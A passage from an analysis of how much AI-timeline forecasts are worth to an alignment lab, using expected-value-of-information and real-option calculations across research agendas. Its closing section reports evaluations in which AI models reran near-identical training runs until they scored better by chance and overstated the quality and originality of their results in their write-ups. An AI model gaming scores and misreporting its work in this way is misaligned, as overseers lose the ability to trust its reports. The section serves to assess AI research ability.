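Most of the actions on Brundage's list are policy work. "Basic safety research" is a single item, so the list can't help a lab decide which safety research to do. The discussion under his post also contains an exception that is large for an alignment lab. Brundage accepted there that very large funding decisions might depend on the date, and said that if he rewrote the post, he would mention those decisions and some alignment agendas as reasons for further timelines work.

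One reader saw value in learning that the chance of AGI by 2050 was above 10 percent, but much less in learning whether it was one-third or two-thirds. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to work on AI risk at all, because 10 percent may be enough. But the two-agenda lab switches at about 36 percent, so it would change its agenda if its estimate of early arrival rose from one-third to two-thirds, but not if it rose from 2 percent to 10 percent.

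In 2025, *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, put the complaint more bluntly, arguing that a plan that every new forecast could overturn is probably too fragile to be worth starting. A campaign for a pause makes sense over a wide range of dates. But a lab's choice can also be sensitive to forecasts because two good agendas are closely matched, as S and L are at 40 percent, and the lab may have no agenda that works across a wide range of dates and is as good as either.

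A reply to the post listed decisions that do turn on dates:

- Which politicians should campaigners try to influence? It matters whether the current US administration will still be in office when governments make the most important decisions about AI.
- Should researchers spend time on public communication now? They may get little from it if the people in charge later won't remember anything said in 2025.
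- Should a student go to graduate school, or start work immediately?
- When should philanthropists spend their money?
- How much is technical safety research on today's models worth?

Someone else in the discussion thought the difference between five years and seven didn't matter for policy, since governments would need the same laws either way. Both points can be right. Counting from 2025, five and seven years both fall after the presidential term that ends in January 2029, so changing a forecast from one to the other wouldn't help campaigners decide which administration to focus on. Changing it from five years to three would help, because the date would then fall within that term.

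### The thresholds in 2026

Under Wentworth's rule, the importance of dates depends on how likely AGI is to arrive within his thresholds. Nathan Helm-Burger made this point in *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* (2022). He mostly agreed with Wentworth's premises, but he expected AGI in about ten years, give or take five, and put a 5 percent chance on explosive self-improvement within the next five years. Because there might be as little as five years left, he gave less weight to mentoring and to research that needs many consecutive years of work. He wanted a secure facility for testing dangerous models, which the field would eventually need, so building it early would not waste effort.

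Expected dates have since become much closer. Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, recalled a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. *AI Timelines*, an index of LessWrong posts, includes a November 2025 post about Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027. In January 2026, Forethought's short-timelines scenario put the full automation of AI research and development at the end of 2027. By December 2026, that date was about 13 months away, well inside Wentworth's first threshold.

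The table below shows how this affects the two-agenda lab, where "early" still means within 18 months. The calculation uses the same chance of arrival every year, a crude assumption that probably overstates the chance of very early arrival when the median is distant. The last column gives how accurate a panel must be before the lab should act on its answer.

| Median arrival | Chance within 18 months | Chance within five years | EVPI | Accuracy needed |
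|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years away | 3% | 11% | 0.3 | 94% |
| 12 years away | 8% | 25% | 0.7 | 86% |
| 5 years away | 19% | 50% | 1.7 | 71% |
| 3 years away | 29% | 68% | 2.6 | 57% |

Wentworth's conclusion is nearly right if the median is 30 years. Perfect information is worth more than five times as much if the median is five years, so timing is relevant by his own rule. But a panel that is right 70 percent of the time has value to this lab only once the median falls just below five years.

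The 18-month threshold may also be shorter now. Wentworth accepted in 2022 that it would shrink if implementation became faster, and an April 2026 post in the same LessWrong index reports that AI systems can often do massive software tasks when the results are easy to check. If a team could now deploy its best idea in six months, the chance of AGI arriving in that time would be about 7 percent with a five-year median, and the lab could safely spend longer looking for a better idea. But faster coding doesn't get a lab access to a company's models or persuade the company to use its method, and the results of alignment work are often hard to check.

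A change in the forecast can more easily reverse a hiring decision. Suppose a beginner needs four years of training, while an experienced researcher can start now. Again assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI arriving, the beginner has a 79 percent chance of finishing training before AGI if the median forecast is 12 years away, and a 57 percent chance if it is five. To be the better hire, the beginner would eventually have to be about 1.3 times as productive as the experienced researcher under the 12-year forecast, and about 1.7 times under the five-year one. A lab that expects a ratio of 1.5 should therefore hire the beginner if the median is 12 years away and the experienced researcher if it is five.

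Forethought reaches similar conclusions about other slow investments. Outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The same is true of supporting candidates for junior political offices, who need time to reach more powerful ones, and of building up AI safety research in China. But short timelines increase the value of detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now.

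Much of a lab's work would stay the same. Research that improves tests of dangerous capabilities is useful whichever of these dates is right, and a lab that is confident AGI won't arrive before 2035 has little reason under Wentworth's rule to care whether it arrives in 2035 or 2045. Forethought also notes that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AGI comes later. But some of the work that is useful on long timelines has to start early. A lab that stops training beginners because of a 19 percent chance of AGI within 18 months will be short of experienced researchers in the much more likely case that AGI takes longer.

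## The case for planning across the whole range of dates

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold a distribution wide enough to include both short and long timelines, and should plan for all of it rather than try to decide between them. A lab that takes this advice does not need an exact date. It looks for work that will be useful whenever dangerous capabilities arrive, and decides how much weight to give each part of the range.

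### Why the distribution should be wide

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

His first argument for such a wide interval is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow range must think that peers who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, though between equals that happens half the time. He also points out that people famous for one date often have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is a leading figure in the short-timelines camp. His most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that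 it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gives a 28 percent chance that it will arrive during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after and 24 percent later than that. Under this distribution, a planner who assumed it would arrive in the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

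The argument from disagreement is good advice for an outsider, but someone who has found a specific flaw in the long forecasts has less reason to average them in. A wide distribution can also have most of its probability at one end. Kokotajlo gives about 63 percent to arrival before January 2033, while Ord gives about 20 percent to the next five years. The lab in the two-agenda example switches at 36 percent. With a cut-off five or six years away, it would pick S (short-term work on current models) on Kokotajlo's distribution and L (the long programme) on Ord's. A forecast could therefore still change the lab's choice, even though both distributions are broad.

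Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He expects it to last until the events happen, when only hasty measures will be possible, so waiting in effect means relying on them. He also says officials shouldn't pick whichever credible date suits them, and compares those who do to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Under the purchase rule, a forecast good enough to settle the question would arrive too late to be worth much, but this doesn't count against a rougher forecast that a lab could have next month.

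Planning for the whole range makes some slow projects look better. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But by his estimates, the book would keep 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He lists foundational research, PhDs and training students in AI safety among such options.

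If advanced AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a different world. Ord notes that by 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may have a strong chip industry of its own, and the core technology may have changed as much as it did in the previous nine years. He is therefore less keen on work tailored to today's conditions. This makes it harder to find one agenda that suits both ends of the range, because the work that is ready soonest is usually the most closely fitted to current systems.

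### Safety measures that a lab could use at any time

Google DeepMind has built its safety plan around this problem. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find 2030 plausible. They conclude that a frontier developer needs an "anytime" approach, with safety measures it could put in place quickly if it had to. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit into how companies already train and run models, such as using AI to help people judge a model's outputs, monitoring a model in use, and restricting what it can access.

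A plan that has to be ready in time leaves out some of the strongest ideas. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches might give more general theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether these would be ready in time. Their plan excludes foundational work that could take many years, although they think it may offer greater safety benefits. They also defer the new risks of superintelligence, because they expect AI capabilities to improve without large sudden jumps relative to inputs such as computing power. Researchers could then see these risks coming and work on them with better evidence.

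An anytime measure is useful early by design, but its value at a late date depends on what AI looks like by then. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind assume that developers will keep using the current paradigm, in which systems improve through learning and search with more computation and data. They defend this assumption mainly over a five-year horizon. If progress within the paradigm stalls, they expect their plan to fail fairly gracefully, since the dangerous systems won't have arrived. If a new paradigm replaces it, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate.

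The company still uses forecasts. To guard against misuse, it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests its models against them. Staff need to forecast when a model will cross a threshold so they know how soon the matching safeguards have to be ready. When a model will cross a threshold is a much narrower question than when AGI will arrive, and the answer affects the schedule more than the choice of agenda.

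Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use a similar phrase, "anytime preparedness", for a plan that keeps the long-term work. They want to build what they call a Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals. In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail that estimates how much harm an AI system could do by carrying out a user's request. In the longer term, they would train a new system from scratch on a Bayesian objective, which they expect to give much stronger guarantees. They would pursue both at once so that they can use the best results available whenever the danger comes, though they accept that only the weaker short-term version may be ready by then.

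For a lab, the two plans differ largely in staffing. The DeepMind plan focuses on work that could be ready soon. The Scientist AI plan requires people for a quick project and a slow one at the same time, and a small lab may not have enough people to do both well.

### Sorting plans by how much they depend on the date

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues divides policies into two groups. Some are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends and forums for international coordination. For AI companies, they include safety research and evaluation. Other policies make sense only on particular timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if transformative AI is coming soon, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs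 if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their assumptions about timing openly and plan when to revisit them.

They also match the timing of a response to the kind of evidence available. Security measures should respond to demonstrated AI capabilities, without waiting for wide deployment. Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts are, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses, but governments have to set up the systems to deliver it years ahead.

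According to the report, better forecasting is useful even if the plan is to adapt, because the people adapting need to know what to watch. Good leading indicators reduce the risk of surprise, better tests distinguish real progress from inflated scores, and a record of capability trends gives people grounds for reopening a decision. Suggested triggers include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research. This approach shifts spending from predicting a year, which Sarma and colleagues rate as one of the least robust signals, to measuring progress as it happens.

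They are cautious about making such triggers automatic. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached near-top scores on tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A lab that intends to adapt therefore needs someone to track the indicators and someone with the authority to act on them.

For an alignment lab, the sorting has the same gap as Brundage's list, because "safety research" covers both a ten-year theory programme and a one-year monitoring tool. The lab still has to estimate what each agenda would deliver at each date.

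### Adding a robust agenda to the example

Suppose the two-agenda lab finds a third option, R, which pays 7 whether the capability arrives early or late.

| | Early arrival (0.4) | Late arrival (0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda S | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Agenda L | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |
| Agenda R | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Without a forecast, R is the lab's best choice, even though it is never the best agenda once the date is known. Choosing it raises the lab's expected payoff from 6.4 to 7.0. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) falls from 3.0 to 2.4, because the lab would still average 9.4 if it knew the date.

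The panel that is right 70 percent of the time loses more than half its value. If it answers "late", the lab's chance of early arrival falls to 22 percent and L is worth 7.22, slightly more than R. If it answers "early", the chance rises to 61 percent and S is worth 7.65. With the panel's help, the lab can expect an average of 7.42, the same as before R existed. But the lab can now get 7.0 from R without any help, so the panel's value drops from 1.02 to 0.42.

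| How often the panel is right | EVSI with S and L | EVSI with S, L and R |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.02 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 2.34 | 1.74 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 2.40 |

This reverses the earlier decision to buy the panel. The panel's price and the three-month wait together subtract 0.68 units, so with R available, buying it would leave the lab 0.26 units worse off. The lab should start work on R instead.

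If R were slightly better, worth 7.7 at either date, the panel would be worthless because the lab would stay with R whichever answer the panel gave. Perfect information would still be worth 1.7, so even a lab with a very good robust agenda could gain from a highly accurate forecast, if one were available.

Having a robust agenda can make forecasts more valuable. The 70 percent panel was worth nothing to a lab that put the chance of early arrival at 60 percent and had only S and L. An answer of "late" lowers that chance to 39 percent, which is still too high for the lab to choose L but low enough for it to choose R. With R available, the panel is therefore worth 0.30. R makes forecasts less useful to labs near the old switching point of 36 percent and more useful to some labs further away.

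### When no robust agenda exists

An agenda with the same value at both dates can still be too weak to choose. In the example, S and L are each worth 6.14 when the chance of early arrival is 36 percent. If R is worth less than that, no lab should pick it, whatever the lab believes about timing. If R is worth between 6.14 and 6.4, it is the best choice for some labs, but a lab that puts the chance of early arrival at 40 percent keeps S as its default. The 70 percent panel is then worth its original 1.02.

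The lab could try to build a robust agenda by dividing its staff. If results are proportional to staff, putting 57 percent of people on S and the rest on L yields the same 6.14 at either date, but this is a lower expected payoff than from S alone. Splitting beats S alone only if a smaller team achieves more than its proportional share. With an even split, each half-sized team has to achieve more than about 52 percent of what a full one would. That is plausible when the last few people on a project add little, but much less so for a lab of six, where three people may not be able to run the experiments at all.

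A lab has no robust agenda when everything it could finish soon would be obsolete or too weak by a late date, and everything strong enough for a late date needs years the lab may not have. The theory of rational agents would not help by an early date unless partial results are useful, and Wentworth, Nesov and their critics disagreed about whether they are. Tools built for the internals of today's models would not help at a late date if developers move to a different kind of system. Better tests of dangerous capabilities probably come closest to being useful at both dates, although they detect danger without removing it.

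A lab in this position has to choose a date to plan for, and a forecast may be worth buying. It may also be able to avoid committing all its funds at once by releasing them in steps and changing course as evidence comes in.

### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

So far the calculation has weighted each date by its probability. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney separates the question of which arrival dates are likely from the question of which would let people have more impact, and thinks the first has received far more attention. The second question is about leverage, which is how much a unit of work changes the outcome given a particular arrival date. A lab that wants to do the most good should weight each date by its probability multiplied by its leverage.

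Several people think leverage is highest if AI arrives soon. *Timelines to what?* summarizes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's case for this as neglectedness and tractability. If there is little time, few other people will have started work on the problem, so each person's contribution counts for more. The work is also easier to aim, because researchers probably already know which companies will build the systems, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in charge.

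Ord accepts that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it.

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill dispute the extra weight in their January 2026 note for Forethought. They argue that neglectedness is only part of leverage. Longer timelines also give the field time to grow and people time to understand the problem better. For growth, they cite the effective altruism community's historical rate of 10 to 25 percent a year. They add that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future is afterward, which may depend on when AI arrives. They therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk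 by the expected value of the future if no takeover happens.

To estimate that value, they make a rough calculation for three dates at which AI research and development might become fully automated. They assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible, and that this requires avoiding four kinds of failure. They each then estimate the chance of avoiding each failure, given that the earlier ones haven't happened.

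| | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Society reflects and compromises well | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
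| Product | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

(The note prints 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 result, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16.)

Taylor estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if the date is 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill estimates 1.54 times as much. Assuming both dates are equally likely, someone choosing between them should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29 percent more with a 2027 date, by Taylor's estimate, or 54 percent more, by MacAskill's. The value is lower for 2027 than for 2035 mainly because a fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and lower for 2045 mainly because authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence by then.

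Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would clear this bar, and should focus on early dates. They think funders probably wouldn't, because it is hard to spend very large sums well in a year or two. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, they tentatively favour even later dates. An alignment lab has some experienced researchers and some money. Its current staff can do more than usual if AI arrives soon, while its money for future hires may achieve more if AI arrives later.

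The calculation is too uncertain to give a lab a multiplier for weighting dates. Taylor and MacAskill describe several of the inputs as guesses, and say that they could easily have ranked the short timeline higher if they had made the estimates on a different day. Most of the gap also comes from the last two rows, which depend on what counts as good values. With only the first two rows, 2035 is worth just 4 percent more than 2027 on Taylor's numbers and 6 percent more on MacAskill's. A lab that cares mostly about avoiding catastrophe and dictatorship therefore has little reason to discount early arrival on these grounds. The note does show that the neglect of early arrival isn't enough to justify giving it three times the weight, because a lab would also need to estimate everything else that differs between the dates.

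### How weights change the choice

*Timelines to what?*, published by the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assigns numbers to the weights. It first replaces the date of a capability with the dates of the most important decisions about AI, some of which will come before the capability and some after. Greenblatt endorsed a rough split of 15 percent of this importance before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. The post then assumes that, compared with 2029–2036, work has three times the leverage if the date is before 2029 and one-third if it is after 2036. Rescaled to total 100 percent, the weights for the four periods are about 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent.

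The leverage multipliers come from a 2024 internal staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post says they could be completely wrong. They reverse the result of its main example, in which someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective each year until the end of 2036. Without the multipliers, the degree wins by 63 to 60, because 1.4 times the importance of 2029–2036 is slightly more than the importance of the whole period from 2027. With them, it loses by 63 to 90. Any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 would reverse the decision, so the case against the degree doesn't depend on a multiplier as high as three.

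The two-agenda lab is just as sensitive. If "early" means before 2029, a raw weight of 15 percent is well below the 36 percent switching point, so the lab picks L. With a weight of 44 percent and the same expected dates, it picks S, or R if it has a robust agenda that yields 7.

Weights also determine which labs should pay for a forecast. The table below shows the choice between S and L again, with the early payoffs multiplied by the leverage of early work relative to late work. The last two rows use Taylor's and MacAskill's ratios and assume that a unit of research reduces takeover risk equally at both dates. For experienced researchers, they think the assumption should be more favourable to early work.

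| Leverage of early work relative to late work | Chance of early arrival above which the lab picks S | Chances at which a 70% panel has value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 7% to 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 19% to 56% |
| 1/1.29 (Taylor's ratio) | 42% | 23% to 63% |
| 1/1.54 (MacAskill's ratio) | 46% | 27% to 67% |

A lab that puts the chance of early arrival at 40 percent has no use for the panel if it gives early work three times the leverage, because it would work on S even if the panel said "late". If it gives both dates equal leverage, the panel is worth buying at a low enough price. With either of the last two ratios, the lab would work on L without the panel, so it would be paying for the chance that the panel says "early". A lab that puts the chance at 10 percent has a use for the panel only if it gives early work three times the leverage.

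A lab should therefore settle its weights before it estimates the value of a forecast, and it should check that its payoffs don't already include them. If S has an early payoff of 10 partly because few others would be working on the problem, multiplying that payoff by three would count neglectedness twice.

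## Staging the commitment and keeping the right to switch

A lab that commits staff and money in stages holds what economists call a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to continue, expand, switch or abandon a project after learning more. Economists have valued such options for wilderness areas, factories and power plants, and most of the reasoning also applies to research agendas.

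### Why an irreversible choice has to clear a higher bar

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it in the future. Planners who preserve the area now can still develop it later, but they can't undo development. Comparing the average benefits of the two choices misses this difference. Arrow and Fisher showed that even planners who don't mind risk should subtract something from the estimated benefits of development, because developing the area removes the chance to act on what they learn later.

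The subtraction became known as quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It adds that uncertainty and irreversibility justify a delay only if there is also an opportunity to learn.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a firm can build a factory for $1,600 that produces one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today has an expected profit of $600, so under the usual textbook rule the firm should build.

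If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $773 in today's money. It gives up the first year's sale but avoids owning a factory that loses $400 if the price falls. Building today gives up the option to wait, which is worth $773, so the firm should build now only if the expected profit is at least that much. With realistic figures for a larger project, the benefits may have to be double the cost before a firm should go ahead.

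Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two kinds of option value are related. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning to someone who waits. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting, including the value of learning. A firm that waited a year and then built the factory whatever the price would make about $545. Knowing the price before deciding adds about $227. But the delay itself costs about $55 compared with building today, so the net value of waiting is about $173. The purchase rule for forecasts has the same form: the value of the information minus the cost of delay.

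### What a lab can learn only by doing the work

A firm can see how the price of widgets changes without building a factory, but a lab often has to try a research method to find out whether it works. *Investments of uncertain cost* (Pindyck, 1993) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a project that takes time to complete. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the project will need, and it resolves only as the work proceeds. Input cost uncertainty is about the prices and quantities of labour and materials, and it comes from outside the firm.

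External uncertainty is a reason to delay investing, since the firm can watch prices without spending anything, while technical uncertainty is a reason to start, since the firm also learns from the first stage of work how hard the rest will be. Pindyck's example was the decision to start or continue building a nuclear power plant in the 1980s, when a utility faced both kinds of uncertainty.

In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) model research projects that the funder can review at every stage, using the latest information. Starting a project doesn't commit such a funder to finishing it, so it can be right to pay for the next stage of a project that will probably never be completed.

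Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alignment method has a 30 percent chance of working. A pilot study would take 2 researcher-years and show whether it works, the full programme would take another 18, and success would be worth 50 researcher-years. A lab that had to commit all 20 researcher-years upfront would expect to lose 5 (0.3 × 50 − 20). A lab that can stop after the pilot expects to gain 7.6 (0.3 × (50 − 18) − 2). It would stop after about seven in ten such pilots, and a reviewer would be wrong to count those pilots as failures.

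For most labs, the arrival date of dangerous capabilities is an external uncertainty. The lab gets roughly the same news about AI progress whether it has staffed agenda S, agenda L or neither. Whether an alignment method is tractable is mainly a technical uncertainty, which means someone has to work on the method to resolve it. A panel on timelines can't tell the lab whether a tool for reading a model's internal states will detect hidden goals. The lab won't find out by waiting a year either, unless another group does the work in the meantime.

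There are exceptions, since staff who build capability tests learn about timing through their own research, and a safety team inside an AI company may be able to influence that timing. External uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it will clear up in time, and Ord's *Broad Timelines* gave reasons to expect that uncertainty about transformative AI will last until the events themselves.

The distinction still helps with staffing. A lab that is unsure when AI will arrive should be slow to sign a large contract that is useful only if AI arrives late. If it is unsure whether a theory of rational agents can produce anything useful, it should put two people on the hardest part of that theory now, while most of its staff work on something else. It can then stop at the end of a stage, as the British research funder ARIA did when it cancelled a planned stage of a safety programme.

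### Waiting for the forecast, or starting before it arrives

In the two-agenda example, the lab puts the chance of early arrival at 40 percent, and committing to S gives it an expected payoff of 6.4. A panel that was right 70 percent of the time would raise this to 7.42 if it could report at once. If the panel needs a year and the lab does nothing until then, the lab keeps 70 percent of every payoff if arrival is early and 95 percent if it is late. S would then yield 7 if arrival is early or 3.8 if it is late, and L would yield 0.7 or 8.55.

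The lab then follows the panel's answer, with this expected payoff:

0.28 × 7 + 0.18 × 3.8 + 0.12 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 8.55 = 6.32

The first two terms are for an answer of "early", when the lab picks S, and the last two are for "late", when it picks L. The total is slightly below the 6.4 the lab would get by committing to S today, so it would do better to commit now without consulting the panel. In Traeger's terms, the panel is worth 0.91 to a lab that waits, because without the panel that lab would pick L and get 5.41, but the lab loses 0.99 by waiting.

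Alternatively, the lab could start S now and switch to L if the panel says "late". By then L would pay 0.7 if arrival were early after all, and 8.1 if it were late. The late payoff is a little worse than if the lab had waited with an empty office, because some people and tools don't transfer. If the panel says "early", the lab has lost nothing, since S has been running all year:

0.28 × 10 + 0.18 × 4 + 0.12 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 8.1 = 7.01

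The same forecast, delivered on the same day, is worth 0.61 units to a lab that can switch but nothing to a lab whose first choice is final, because that lab should commit to S without it. At five researcher-years per unit, 0.61 units is about three researcher-years, so a panel that takes two researcher-years would be worth commissioning for a lab that can switch.

The table gives the expected payoff at other levels of accuracy, before paying for the panel. Committing to S yields 6.40 throughout.

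| How often the panel is right | Wait a year, then choose | Start S, switch on "late" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.78 | 6.40 |
| 70% | 6.32 | 7.01 |
| 80% | 6.86 | 7.62 |
| 90% | 7.39 | 8.24 |
| 100% | 7.93 | 8.86 |

Waiting is better than committing to S only if the panel is right at least 71.5 percent of the time. For a lab that can switch, the panel has to be right just over 60 percent of the time. (At 60 percent the lab would ignore the panel and stay with S, which is why the entry is 6.40.)

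The lab should start with S, the agenda that suffers more from a delay. A year's delay takes 3 units off S's payoff in the early case but only 0.45 off L's payoff in the late case. If the lab started with L and switched to S when the panel said "early", it would get at most 6.54, even if it lost nothing but the year by switching.

Switching is worthwhile only if L's late payoff after the switch is at least about 6.66, or 74 percent of the original 9. Below that, the lab should ignore the panel and stay with S. If the switch lost nothing beyond the year's delay, L's late payoff would rise to 8.55, adding 0.19 to the lab's expected payoff, or about one researcher-year. The lab should spend roughly that much at most on making the switch easier, for instance by keeping one theorist on the staff, hiring people who can work on either agenda, or paying extra for a compute contract it can leave.

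Forecasts and flexibility compete for the same budget, but up to a point each makes the other more valuable. That point comes when switching is so easy that a lab doesn't need forecasts, and most labs are well short of it. They can move people to a new agenda within a few months, but the agenda itself needs years.

A good robust agenda is still hard to beat. Agenda R, which yielded 7 at either date, matches the plan to start S and switch, and it doesn't need a panel. Once the panel's cost of 0.4 units is subtracted from the switching plan, R is clearly better.

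### Leaving the work to AI researchers

If AI systems will be able to do research before dangerous capabilities arrive, a lab could leave part of its alignment agenda to them and spend its own time on something else. This is another reason to wait, since the lab expects the work to take less human effort later.

Ord (2014) had discussed the general problem a decade earlier in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which looks at five considerations that make work more valuable at one time than another. Nearsightedness favours later work, because people can't see the details of a distant threat and may prepare for the wrong one. Course setting favours early work, because it is easier to change a field's direction before it has gone far. Self-improvement and growth also favour an early start, since new skills and recruits stay useful for years. Serial depth, the need to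 do some steps in sequence, favours starting early on problems that can't be solved faster by adding people.

Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade. That decade ended in 2024, and he didn't have AI researchers in mind as the later workforce. AI researchers would strengthen the nearsightedness argument for waiting, since they would work on the actual systems of their day. They would weaken the argument for growing the workforce early, since a lab might be able to copy a capable AI researcher instead of training a person. Serial depth would still be a reason to start early, although an AI that works faster than people could finish a sequence of steps sooner.

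Whether labs can count on this is partly an empirical question, and two evaluations from October 2026 appear to support opposite answers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight machine-learning tasks, each with its own data and scoring code, and gave the model under test 40 hours on one high-end chip. The model proposed experiments, and the same separate coding agent carried them out in every run. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline for the models.

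The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Efficiency relative to the experts had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. Over two more years, the faster rate would multiply it by 256 and the slower rate by about 3.3. A lab that plans to leave work to AI systems is therefore relying heavily on its guess about which trend will last. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only every 14.6 months, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant acceleration.

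The second evaluation, by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could complete a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group gave each of two models 3,000 hours of chip time and asked for a new training technique. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated the quality and originality of their results in their write-ups.

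Two newer models still didn't match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method but stopped after several negative experiments. It was about 1.7 times as efficient as the experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, although the uncertainty range included equal efficiency. The use of newer models therefore explains only part of the difference between the two evaluations.

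A more likely explanation is that the tasks require different things. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and a fast, reliable score, whereas Epoch AI's models had to find their own idea and decide whether it worked. None of the 540 official submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, though none of the human submissions did either. They also found that the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human runs, people first measured the random variation between training runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, which could also lead a model to drop a good method after a few bad results.

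Much alignment work resembles Epoch AI's task more than TasteVal's, since there is usually no score for whether a model has hidden goals. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring function, so the models might have compared better with people who also lacked it.

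Choosing what to study is harder to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so Fable 5 was a little over a third of the way from chance to human agreement. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' research proposals with work that people later published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than those people would also score badly.

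A lab has more reason to defer experiments with a clear measure of success, such as tuning a monitor against a fixed set of test cases, than to defer choosing problems, building the measures, or learning to check AI-written research. Deferral makes learning to check that research more urgent, because someone has to notice when a write-up is misleading.

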